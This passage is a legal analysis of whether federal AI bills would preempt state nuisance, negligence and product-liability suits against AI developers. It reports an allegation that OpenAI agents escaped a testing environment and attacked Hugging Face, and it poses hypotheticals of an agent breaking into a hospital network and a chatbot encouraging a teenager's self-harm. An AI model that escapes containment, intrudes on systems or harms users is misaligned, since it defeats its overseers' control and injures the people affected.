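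The question left open in 2011 is now before the Supreme Court in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder sued oil companies in 2018 under Colorado law, including public nuisance law, to recover the cost of coping with climate change. The plaintiffs have not asked for an order limiting emissions. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in 2025. A federal appeals court had rejected a similar suit by New York City in 2021, reasoning that damages large enough to change how companies produce oil would regulate emissions across state and national borders.

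The Supreme Court heard argument in the Boulder climate case on October 5, 2026, and there is no reported ruling. The Trump administration urged the Court to end the suit, according to Thakore and Kim's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Kusnetz wrote in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) that more than two dozen similar cases could depend on the result.

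A ruling for the oil companies could hurt AI plaintiffs in two ways. If the Court reads the Clean Air Act's savings clauses narrowly, developers will ask courts to read an AI bill's savings clause the same way. If it holds that the Constitution leaves interstate pollution to federal law, developers will argue that it also leaves claims over AI models to federal law, because the models serve customers in every state. The second argument seems weak, because ordinary products also cross state lines and state tort law has always covered them.

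### The protection Congress gave gun makers

In 2005, Congress set out to end this kind of suit against gun manufacturers with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Starting in 1998, dozens of cities had sued the manufacturers, many for public nuisance, over crimes committed with their guns. Congress objected in the statute's findings that such suits used the courts to bypass legislatures.

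Unlike most preemption clauses, the act forbids anyone to bring a "qualified civil liability action" in any state or federal court, meaning a suit against a manufacturer or seller over harm resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The definition covers suits by governments and lists abatement and injunctions alongside damages, so a plaintiff can't avoid the ban by asking for a different remedy.

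The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun makers and sellers from many suits, has six exceptions, including ones for some defective products, broken contracts and warranties, and sellers who negligently entrust a gun to a dangerous person. The most litigated exception allows a suit if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and the violation caused the harm. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that New York's general nuisance statute did not qualify because it was not the kind of law Congress meant. But in 2019 Connecticut's highest court held that a general statute on unfair trade practices did qualify, which allowed families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims to sue Remington over its advertising. New York then enacted a nuisance statute specifically for the gun industry, and in 2025 an appeals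 court refused to strike it down.

That exception favors state laws aimed at one industry, whereas most AI preemption bargains would displace such laws and spare general ones. A sponsor who copied it into an AI bill could end a general nuisance claim and preserve a state statute on how companies market AI, perhaps without intending either.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court set a demanding test for this exception. Mexico had sued American gun companies, alleging that they kept selling through some dealers they knew were supplying traffickers. To fit the exception, Mexico argued that the companies had aided the dealers' illegal sales. All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that to aid a crime, a company must take part in it and want it to succeed. Knowing about the crime and failing to stop it is not enough, and Mexico had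 not identified specific sales that the manufacturers had aided.

An AI law with the same structure would bar Suit C almost exactly as the gun law barred the cities' suits, because criminals used the model to attack the utilities. The attorney general could plead that the developer kept selling access after learning of the attacks, but Mexico's similar allegations failed. The state would have its best chance if it could show that the developer knowingly kept serving a particular attacker's account. That would put the developer much closer to the crime than a gun maker, which usually sells through distributors and never meets the buyer. Suits A and B would probably fall outside the bar, since nobody in them criminally misused the product.

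### Surviving preemption and still losing

Even without federal preemption, courts disagree about whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance, and the opioid cases are the best evidence of this. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson for marketing opioid painkillers. It held that the state's nuisance law protects rights shared by the community, whereas the right not to be harmed by a medicine belongs to individuals. It added that the company no longer controlled the pills after selling them and could face unlimited liability if the state won. In December 2024, Ohio's highest court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products, even when a government seeks only abatement. That ruling removed the legal basis for a $650 million award to two counties.

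Other courts have accepted the theory. In 2022 a federal judge found Walgreens liable for a public nuisance in San Francisco because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without adequate checks. The company later settled for about $230 million. In October 2025 a federal appeals court revived a suit by a West Virginia city and county against drug distributors, rejecting the trial judge's view that the state's nuisance law did not apply to them.

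Oklahoma's reasons seem sensible for products that leave the seller's hands, but the reason about control does not fit most frontier models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a drug maker cannot recall pills from a patient's cabinet. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files anyone can download and run, cannot recall them either. The shared right is also easier to identify in Suit C, because the attacks disrupted water supplies and emergency calls. Causation would be harder for the state to prove, because criminals came between the developer's conduct and the harm.

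### The government suits against OpenAI

In California's suit, the alleged attackers are the developer's own agents rather than criminals. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

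The state pleads public nuisance and relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak defense to nuisance, since a common practice can still endanger the public. It would better support preemption, because an industry-wide problem is a natural subject for one federal rule.

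California has a stronger nuisance case on control and causation than Oklahoma had, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and nobody outside the company had to misuse them for the harm to occur. The state must also show a danger to the public at large, since the known victims are mostly organizations whose systems the agents entered. To show that danger, the state argues in its complaint that any service connected to the internet could be at risk.

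Preemption could be a bigger problem for California than for most plaintiffs. The California Attorney General objects to how OpenAI tested unreleased experimental models, and almost all of that conduct is development. If a bill preempted state law "with respect to" AI development, the suit would clearly fall within that subject. If it preempted only laws that specifically regulate development, the state could argue that nuisance law doesn't because it applies to everyone, but the court order it wants would set terms for testing frontier models.

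A bill could also hamper a suit by limiting a state's power to investigate. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a federal banking statute let New York's attorney general sue national banks in court to enforce fair-lending law, but did not let him demand their records on his own authority. The decision depended on that statute's unusual wording. An AI bill that barred states from "enforcing" a law without mentioning investigations would invite a dispute over whether states could still investigate.

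On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer protection statute, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The suit concerns harms to ChatGPT's users, such as addiction and self-harm, so its facts resemble those of Suit B, while its plaintiff resembles that of Suit C.

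In September, Florida went further and asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The two requests could have very different outcomes under a bill that separates development from use. The age limit governs who may use a finished product, while the halt to new models governs development, though Florida bases both on the same nuisance and consumer protection claims.

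A federal judge had already sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Where a case is heard will also matter under a preemption bill. A company normally can't move a case to federal court just by raising preemption as a defense, so state judges would often be the first to interpret the savings clause.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October took a more cautious route by relying on consumer protection laws, and there is no report of a nuisance claim in their suits. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each filed in their own courts, accusing the company of endangering children and misleading consumers. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works.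 Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

Attorneys general like these statutes because, as Tech Times explains, they often allow a separate penalty for each violation and do not require proof that a particular person suffered harm. They also avoid the doubts about nuisance. But they are statutes, so all eight suits would need a clause that saves more than "common law". A clause that saved generally applicable law would probably cover the deception claims. The demand concerning self-improving models would be harder to defend as consumer protection, because no consumer has used those models.

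### The suit to stop frontier development

The nonprofits that sued five developers in November ask for the broadest order, a halt to developing or deploying any new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

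California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that another law forbids. The nonprofits say that the developers endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Those allegations closely resemble the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code, so the suit seems to take much of its substance from nuisance law. The procedure differs, though, because private plaintiffs under this statute must have lost money or property. The nonprofits allege that they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

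The statute lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions and restitution but not damages, so a savings clause limited to damages would not protect this suit. Even a clause that saved all generally applicable law might not be enough. A federal act that sets conditions for developing frontier models implies that companies may develop them. A state court order forbidding development altogether would conflict with that, and the developers could cite the old rule that a savings clause cannot make its statute "destroy itself".

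The nonprofits have a serious argument for an order instead of damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Damages deter a company only up to what it can pay. If a developer is worth $500 billion and risks causing $5 trillion in harm, the threat of a lawsuit makes it weigh only a tenth of that harm. An order issued beforehand does not depend on what the developer can pay, but a judge has to be right about the danger before the harm happens.

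### Suit C, one remedy at a time

In its basic form, Suit C seeks only an order restricting the model. Suppose the attorney general also demands $6 million for what the state spent restoring service after the 14 attacks and $25 million to strengthen the utilities and call centers against further attacks.

The $6 million is ordinary damages, which a developer can pay without changing anything it does. It is the part most likely to survive preemption, though many states do not let a government recover the cost of emergency services from whoever made them necessary.

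The $25 million would pay for abatement, so courts may not treat it as damages. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to fund the removal of lead paint from homes. The court distinguished the fund from damages because the money would remove a continuing danger and any left over would go back to the companies. If Congress saved only "actions for damages", a developer could use that reasoning to argue that the clause does not cover the $25 million. But an order to pay for abatement does not control how anyone builds or sells a model, so a court would be less likely to find that it obstructed a federal safety scheme.

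The order is the most at risk of preemption, mainly because it would require an outside tester to approve the safeguards. If a licensed verifier had already approved them under federal law, the state court would in effect be demanding a second approval, and a developer could make a strong case for conflict preemption. The state could reduce the conflict by accepting the federal verifier as the tester or by asking only for identity checks. Congress can also directly limit what courts may order, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

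The table assumes that each bill's subject covers the state's claim. It leaves conflict preemption aside.

| Wording of the bill | $6 million in damages | $25 million for abatement | Order restricting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempts any state "requirement"; no savings clause | Probably preempted | Probably preempted | Preempted |
| Same, but saves "actions for damages" | Survives | Doubtful | Preempted |
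| Same, but saves "liability at common law" | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain, because "liability" may mean only money |
| Same, but saves generally applicable law | Probably survives | Probably survives | Uncertain, because the order sets terms for AI alone |
| Bars suits over criminal misuse, as the firearms law does | Barred | Barred | Barred |

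## Reading Dean Ball's draft statute and the FRONTIER Act

In 2025, Dean Ball, an analyst who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, drafted a statute that would block certain state AI laws for three years and make large developers publish their safety plans. Injured people could still sue under the common law, and the draft relies on those lawsuits to hold developers responsible. Much of its preemption clause reappears almost word for word in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, so an unclear phrase in Ball's draft could affect real lawsuits.

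### Why Ball relies on lawsuits

In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional essay that introduced his draft, Ball argues that the common law applies to AI systems in a way it traditionally has not applied to internet services. Websites have seldom been liable for what their users post because Section 230 of the Communications Act protects them. Ball writes that people who want new laws on "accountability" really want liability, which already exists. He describes this view as a change of heart, and he thinks Congress may eventually have to "profoundly modify" the common law to keep the AI industry healthy.

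Section 2 of Ball's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* turns these views into a "sense of Congress". Congress would declare that tort law is better suited to a fast-changing technology than fixed rules or licenses, and that states should keep their laws of general applicability, including common law. The declaration would not create a right to sue, but it would matter in a dispute over conflict preemption, because a developer arguing that lawsuits obstruct Congress's purpose would have to explain why Congress endorsed tort law in the same statute.

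Section 4 directs courts to consider two factors in "any action at common law" over harm from AI. One is how the developer distributed the model, for example by running it on its own servers or letting anyone download the weights. The other is whether anyone had "material control", meaning the technical ability and legal authority to direct or change the system in the setting where the harm occurred. In Suit A, both factors would help the hospital if the developer ran the agent on its own servers and could have stopped it. They would help the developer if a customer had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards.

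Section 4 is useful evidence against preemption, although it creates no claim, defense or presumption. Congress would have little reason to tell judges how to decide common-law cases about AI if the same statute abolished those cases. The Supreme Court drew a similar inference from the savings clauses in *Geier* and *Sprietsma*.

### Which laws Ball's draft would block

Section 6(b) would bar states from passing or applying "any law or regulation" that creates "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in a covered subject area, to the extent that those obligations regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. Ball lists four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health.

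Ball's draft uses the phrase "law or regulation", which kept the boating suit in *Sprietsma* from being preempted. But the draft puts "any" before the phrase where the boat act had "a", which weakens the part of the Court's reasoning that relied on the article. Even so, a court would probably read the phrase as covering only statutes and agency rules, especially alongside sections 2 and 4.

Suits A and C would survive whatever the nouns mean, because neither falls within the four subjects. The agent in Suit A was comparing prices when it broke into the hospital's network, but the hospital is not suing over how anyone set a price. Suit C concerns hacking, which is not one of the four subjects.

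Suit B comes closer to being preempted. Ball defines the mental health subject to include "self-harm risk" arising from an AI system's design. A boy who stops taking epilepsy medication may not fit that description, but the Raines' son plainly would. The parents' warning claim also resembles a disclosure mandate. Ball's definition covers requirements to disclose an AI system's limitations, and a 25 percent failure rate in long conversations is a limitation.

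The same draft might give the parents useful evidence. If the developer had at least 25 million monthly users, it would have to publish a document describing the chatbot's intended behavior, with an annex on minors that includes "testing evidence relevant to minors". The parents could compare the annex with the company's own test results.

### The proviso in section 6(c)

Section 6(c) of Ball's draft protects general laws, and laws on the use or deployment of AI, provided that they "do not impose obligations on developers" concerning model development, training, evaluation or release. This is narrower than the protection Ball described in his essay, where he wrote that the draft preserves all common law of general applicability.

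A plaintiff who blames a developer for how it built a model is usually asking a court to enforce an obligation concerning development. The parents in Suit B say that the developer should have designed the chatbot to repeat its safety checks every 20 messages. The developer will argue that if product liability law requires this, the law imposes an obligation concerning development and loses the savings clause's protection. On this reading, the clause would protect claims about how a company ran its chatbot after release but not claims about how it designed the chatbot, which is a large exception for a statute meant to rely on tort law.

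Losing that protection would not by itself end the parents' suit. The developer would still have to show that section 6(b) covers product liability law, and the phrase "law or regulation" probably does not cover it. The parents could also argue that the proviso limits only laws on use and deployment, because it follows that category in the sentence.

The most useful text for arguing against preemption is section 6(f)(2), which says that nothing in "this Act" affects a state's authority to enact or enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. It has no proviso. The developer would object that if section 6(f)(2) saves every general law, the proviso in section 6(c) has no effect. But the proviso would still limit laws on use and deployment. If a state regulated chatbots in schools and developers could comply only by retraining their models, section 6(c) would not protect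 that law. Section 6(f)(2) would not protect it either if a court found that the law targeted developers. A court would probably adopt this reading because it gives each provision a purpose and achieves Ball's aim, though the drafting could be clearer.

Section 9, at the end of Ball's draft, is headed "Savings clauses" but saves only other federal laws and does not mention state tort law. It also leaves Section 230 unchanged. Ball's case for relying on lawsuits assumes that Section 230 does not protect AI developers the way it protects websites. Under his draft, however, a developer could still claim that protection, and the courts would have to decide whether it applies.

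The preemption would end after three years, but it could still permanently block some lawsuits, because many states give an injured person only two years to sue. If a court did read section 6 as barring Suit B, and the boy had died in the first month of preemption, the parents' time to sue would run out before the preemption ended, because the draft has no provision that pauses the deadline.

### The June draft names the common law

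Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, has the most protective savings clause of the three. The section's three-year ban covers "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The section exempts laws of general applicability and provides that it does not abridge or alter "any remedy existing under the common law of any State".

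McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to companies that use AI, reads the draft as leaving product liability and other common-law claims in place. The sponsors' own *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also lists common-law remedies among what the draft "expressly does not preempt".

Those words matter because the preempting phrase, "specifically regulating", is untested. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that no existing preemption statute uses it. He thinks courts might look past a state law's wording to its practical effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. Bullock applies this reasoning to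 state statutes, but a developer could apply it to Suit A and argue that a $40 million verdict is in effect a command to test agents before release. That argument would be serious if the draft spared only general laws, but it is much weaker against a clause that names common-law remedies.

All three suits would probably survive express preemption, but "existing" could mean existing on the day the act passed, which would leave out remedies that courts develop later. The parents in Suit B rely on a wrongful-death statute, so they would also need the words on general applicability. In Suit C, the attorney general wants to restrict who can use a model already on sale, and could also rely on a separate provision that spares laws on how companies distribute or offer AI products after deployment.

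### What changed in July

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office invited comments on the draft before its formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors then rewrote the preemption section, which became section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

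Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it uses broader nouns. States could not create or apply any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three covered subject areas:

- telling the public, a state or anyone else about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- having outsiders audit or verify that work;
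- reporting incidents to government bodies.

The relief would be permanent and would go to every AI developer, including small ones that take on no federal duties under the bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson objects to the lack of a sunset, and to preemption starting at once when the market for licensed verifiers would take years to develop. Large developers would also have at least a year to publish their federal safety plans, so for that year plaintiffs could lose the documents that SB 53 now requires without getting any federal ones.

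"Other requirement" probably includes common-law duties. Under *Riegel*, "requirement" includes them by default, and in *CSX* a similar list of nouns covered negligence. A plaintiff could answer that the neighboring words describe things legislatures and agencies issue, and that courts do not "adopt" rules. But states also "enforce" requirements, and they routinely do so through their courts.

The word "new" gives plaintiffs a better argument, depending on what an obligation has to be newer than. Plaintiffs could say that an obligation is new if it goes beyond what general law already requires of everyone, so the ordinary duty of care would not be new. Developers would say that an obligation is new if it goes beyond the bill's federal duties, so any stricter tort duty would count as new. The plaintiffs' reading seems more natural, since section 9 never compares state obligations with federal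 ones. "New" can't mean adopted after the bill passes, because SB 53 is already in force and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it as one of the statutes section 9 targets.

The savings clause preserves a state's authority over "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements" that do not single out AI developers. The clause repeats the nouns of the preempting sentence, so under the symmetry argument from *Montgomery*, it should save negligence claims if the preempting sentence covers them.

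The FRONTIER Act fixes one problem in Ball's draft. It keeps the draft's proviso about obligations on developers but attaches it only to laws on use and deployment, so the proviso no longer limits general laws.

However, the June draft's reference to common-law remedies is gone. A developer will say that the sponsors removed it on purpose, much as Justice Stevens in *Cipollone* drew conclusions from Congress's rewording of the cigarette clause. The change here is weaker evidence than the one in *Cipollone*, because the June text was only a discussion draft and no committee voted to delete anything. The sponsors replaced the whole section with one structured like Ball's, and may have dropped the reference only as part of that change. Their new summary still describes the targets of preemption as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and does not mention common law.

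The plaintiff must then rely on the phrase "generally applicable", and Bullock notes that experts agree very little about what it means in AI preemption. The plaintiff also cannot count on a judge to resolve the doubt in the state's favor, because the Congressional Research Service reads the Supreme Court's 2016 decision as ending the presumption against preemption in express preemption cases.

### Suits A, B and C under the FRONTIER Act

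Most injury claims will survive without the savings clause if they fall outside the three preempted subjects. The Airline Deregulation Act offers some support for limiting preemption by subject. As LawAI points out, the Act's ban on state regulation of airline rates, routes and services had no effect on existing state laws about airlines' liability for damage. The comparison is imperfect because the same statute preempted Rabbi Ginsberg's claim, and developers will try to describe each lawsuit as a dispute over a listed subject.

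**Suit A** probably falls outside all three. The hospital claims the developer should have tested and monitored its own agent, and that duty involves no disclosure, outside auditor or report to the government.

The developer might point to the auditing subject, which includes requirements to give outsiders access to models, source code and evaluation results so that they can assess how the developer mitigates catastrophic risks. The hospital's expert will want to examine the same material, and a judge may order the developer to hand it over. But that order is part of ordinary court procedure, so it would be odd to call it a new "substantive" obligation. The break-in was also far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is still more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, but must now result from a single incident.

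Careless pleading could still weaken the hospital's case. Alleging that the developer should have hired an outside tester would bring the claim closer to the auditing subject. If the hospital alleged that the developer should have reported earlier break-ins to a state agency, the claim would overlap with the incident-reporting subject, which covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", however small the harm. This wording may be one reason ARI warns that drafting problems could extend the preemption to safety laws that protect patients and consumers.

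**Suit B** contains a design claim and a warning claim. The design claim probably falls outside the listed subjects because it concerns how often the chatbot checks on a distressed user. The warning claim is more likely to be preempted because it requires disclosure, but it should still survive. Section 9 covers only disclosures about catastrophic risk, and a safeguard for one teenager's health does not fit that definition.

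Now suppose the developer's failure rates came from a broader test. The long conversations that made the chatbot support the boy's plan also made it give users instructions for a biological weapon, and the company recorded one failure rate, 25 percent, for both problems. The developer could argue that a duty to publish that figure is a duty to disclose the results of catastrophic-risk testing. The parents should answer that they wanted a warning about medical conversations, which the company could have given without mentioning weapons. If that answer failed, they would have to rely on the savings clause and argue that the duty to warn applies to every manufacturer.

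The bill also preserves state requirements "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harmful uses of AI. This exception does not obviously cover a product liability claim by a 17-year-old's parents, because product liability law protects everyone. But if the developer asks the court to ignore the general duty and look at what that duty would require of a chatbot company, the parents can reply that it would require a safeguard for a minor. That would make it harder for the developer to argue that the exception does not apply.

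**Suit C** depends mostly on what the attorney general asks for. The proposed order would bar unidentified customers from using the model's hacking abilities until an outside tester found the safeguards adequate. An order requiring only identity checks would probably survive preemption, because such checks are not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Requiring an outside tester's approval is very close to the bill's auditing subject if the danger counts as catastrophic, which it may, since an attack on a city's water supply could well injure more than 50 people.

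The attorney general would argue that the state is enforcing nuisance law, which applies to everyone. But the bill preserves orders that are "generally applicable" and do not target AI developers, and a court order naming one developer does not seem to meet either condition. A better argument is that the clause preserves nuisance law and the order is only a remedy under it. A judge might accept that, but the state would be safer leaving the tester out of the order.

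The table shows the likely results before any argument about conflict preemption.

| Claim | Ball's draft | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit A: negligence | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Suit B: defective design | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Suit B: failure to warn | Probably survives, but touches a listed subject | Probably survives | Probably survives; doubtful if the warning concerns catastrophic risk |
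| Suit C: order for identity checks | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Suit C: approval by an outside tester | Survives | Probably survives | Doubtful; probably preempted if the risk is catastrophic |

### Conflict arguments from the rest of the bill

The FRONTIER Act's savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9. Developers can still argue that a lawsuit conflicts with sections 4, 5 or 8, because in *Ouellette* a clause with the same opening did not protect a nuisance claim from preemption by the rest of the Clean Water Act.

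Section 4 gives developers little help. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, with minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, and a developer could always do more than the minimum. The most likely conflict concerns redactions, because the bill lets a developer remove information from its published reports to protect public safety or its own security. If a plaintiff claimed that the developer should have published a figure it had lawfully removed, the developer could argue that Congress left that choice to it. Under *Williamson*, it would also have to show that the choice was important to the federal scheme. That might be possible for details that would help an attacker, but it would be very hard for the failure rates in Suit B.

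Section 5 raises a harder problem. It requires the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to have a licensed verifier assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines that as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In rough terms, a model passes if

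V > p × L

where V is the value of its expected benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if one happens.

Negligence law asks a different question. Under Hand's inequality, a court compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes the federal test easily. Now suppose that a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance to half a percent. It would prevent

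0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

in expected losses, ten times its cost. Leaving it out would be careless, yet the model passes with or without it. A verifier could therefore approve the developer's controls and a jury could find the developer negligent, and both could be right.

A developer would reply that Congress deliberately counted a model's benefits to society, which a jury looking at an injured plaintiff may overlook, and that verdicts would defeat that choice if they made companies hold back models that pass the test. This is probably the most serious argument for conflict preemption under the bill. But the definition is only a benchmark for assessments, and no provision gives a developer the right to release a model that meets it. *Williamson* also makes it difficult to turn a federal judgment about costs and benefits into a limit on what juries may require.

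There is also no clear federal decision that a verdict would contradict. The Commerce Department would approve a verifier's methods when it granted a license, but the verifier would assess each developer itself. The developer would have to describe its response to any recommended corrections, but the bill does not clearly require it to adopt them. ARI complains that this leaves AI companies to do the cost-benefit analysis of releasing a risky model. If ARI is right, that helps plaintiffs, because a company's own judgment cannot preempt state law. The bill appears to allow Commerce to change this by issuing regulations that make some corrections mandatory.

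Section 8 matters most for Suit C. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. The developer could get a hearing, and a federal court in Washington would review the final order. A developer facing a state abatement order would argue that Congress designed this procedure carefully, and that a state judge should not be able to restrict the same model without following it.

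The attorney general has a good answer in the text. Section 8 is the "exclusive means" of restricting a model on this ground only for departments, officers and employees of the United States. Congress would have chosen to bind the President but not the states. The developer would have a stronger position if the Secretary had already examined the model and set conditions on its sale, particularly if the state's order required something different. Even a decision to lift a federal restriction would not settle the matter, because it would mean only that the model posed no imminent catastrophic risk, and a public nuisance can be much less serious.

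### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The bill would abolish some tort claims. With one exception, section 5(q) would bar anyone from suing a licensed verifier under state or federal law for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The savings clause in section 9 does not preserve these claims, because it does not limit section 5. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act omits the immunity, although their summary of the June draft described a similar provision in one sentence.

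The exception is a new federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows the definition from a federal statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness is not enough, and the plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. The plaintiff also could not demand documents until the verifier had a chance to seek dismissal. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be liable.

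Suppose the agent in Suit A had entered 30 hospitals at once, killing 60 patients and destroying $1.5 billion in property. Suppose also that the verifier had skimmed the test results and missed clear signs that the agent broke into networks. The families could not recover from the verifier, because it was careless and perhaps reckless but had no wrongful purpose. If the verifier had instead taken a bribe to approve the developer's controls, the families could probably sue it. The hospitals still could not sue, because the exception does not cover property damage or lost income.

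In the original Suit A, by contrast, the immunity probably would not apply, because one hospital's $40 million loss is not a catastrophe under the bill. The hospital would still have to persuade a state court that the verifier owed it a duty of care, which is often difficult when an auditor's client is someone else. It is odd, though, that a verifier could face an ordinary negligence claim over a smaller loss but be shielded from almost all such claims over a catastrophe.

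Supporters can argue that few firms would take the work without this protection. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and then face claims for billions, which no insurer might be willing to cover. But immunity also removes a reason for verifiers to be careful. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and Bullock warns that such auditors tend to compete by being easy on their clients. He argues that under the Illinois audit law, only possible tort liability would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The federal bill would rely instead on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. Those may work better than lawsuits if the Commerce Department enforces them, but they would not compensate anyone who is harmed.

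Section 5(q) gives verifiers, but not developers, immunity from state claims over catastrophic harm. That omission is plaintiffs' best answer to the conflict arguments. The sponsors knew how to write such an immunity, so it would be strange for a court to infer an unwritten one for developers from the same section.

Developers could benefit indirectly, though. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to someone the plaintiff cannot sue, and reduce the award by that share. If a jury in one of those states valued the families' losses at $600 million and found the verifier 20 percent responsible, the developer would owe $480 million, and the families could not collect the other $120 million from anyone.

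## Reading the moratorium, the Blackburn bill, Anthropic's draft and the Senate plan

Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both give developers federal duties along with relief from state law. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed only the relief. Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard to replace them. Congress does not typically preempt state law without setting a standard, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, and choosing one often helps lawmakers decide which state laws to preempt. Hung (2026) asks what would have happened to a Portland ordinance under this moratorium.

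The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The moratorium's exception for general laws might have protected very little, although its wording looks protective.

### The moratorium's exception for general laws

The ban covered "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A rule of construction still let a state enforce a requirement from "a generally applicable law", but only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on systems without AI that "provide comparable functions".

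*Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that this language would have ended civil liability for harm from AI. The paper has no date or named author, but Democratic staff probably wrote it, since the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, supported a moratorium. The attached text is the original House wording. It predates the exception for criminal penalties that the House added before passing the bill and the link to federal broadband money that Cruz added in the Senate.

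According to the paper, the Supreme Court has made clear that "regulating" includes common-law and product liability claims. That overstates the cases, since *Riegel* concerned the word "requirement" and *Sprietsma* held that "a law or regulation" did not include common-law claims.

The bill's text is better evidence for the paper's view. The rule of construction lists "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not impose on AI unless an exception applied. Congress would have had less reason to mention civil liability if the ban never reached it. The clause implies that the ban would preempt some common-law suits, unlike the savings clause in *Sprietsma*, which implied that some survived. The question is still close, because plaintiffs could answer that legislatures also create civil liability, for instance by letting tenants sue over rent-setting software, so the phrase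 makes sense even if the ban covers only statutes.

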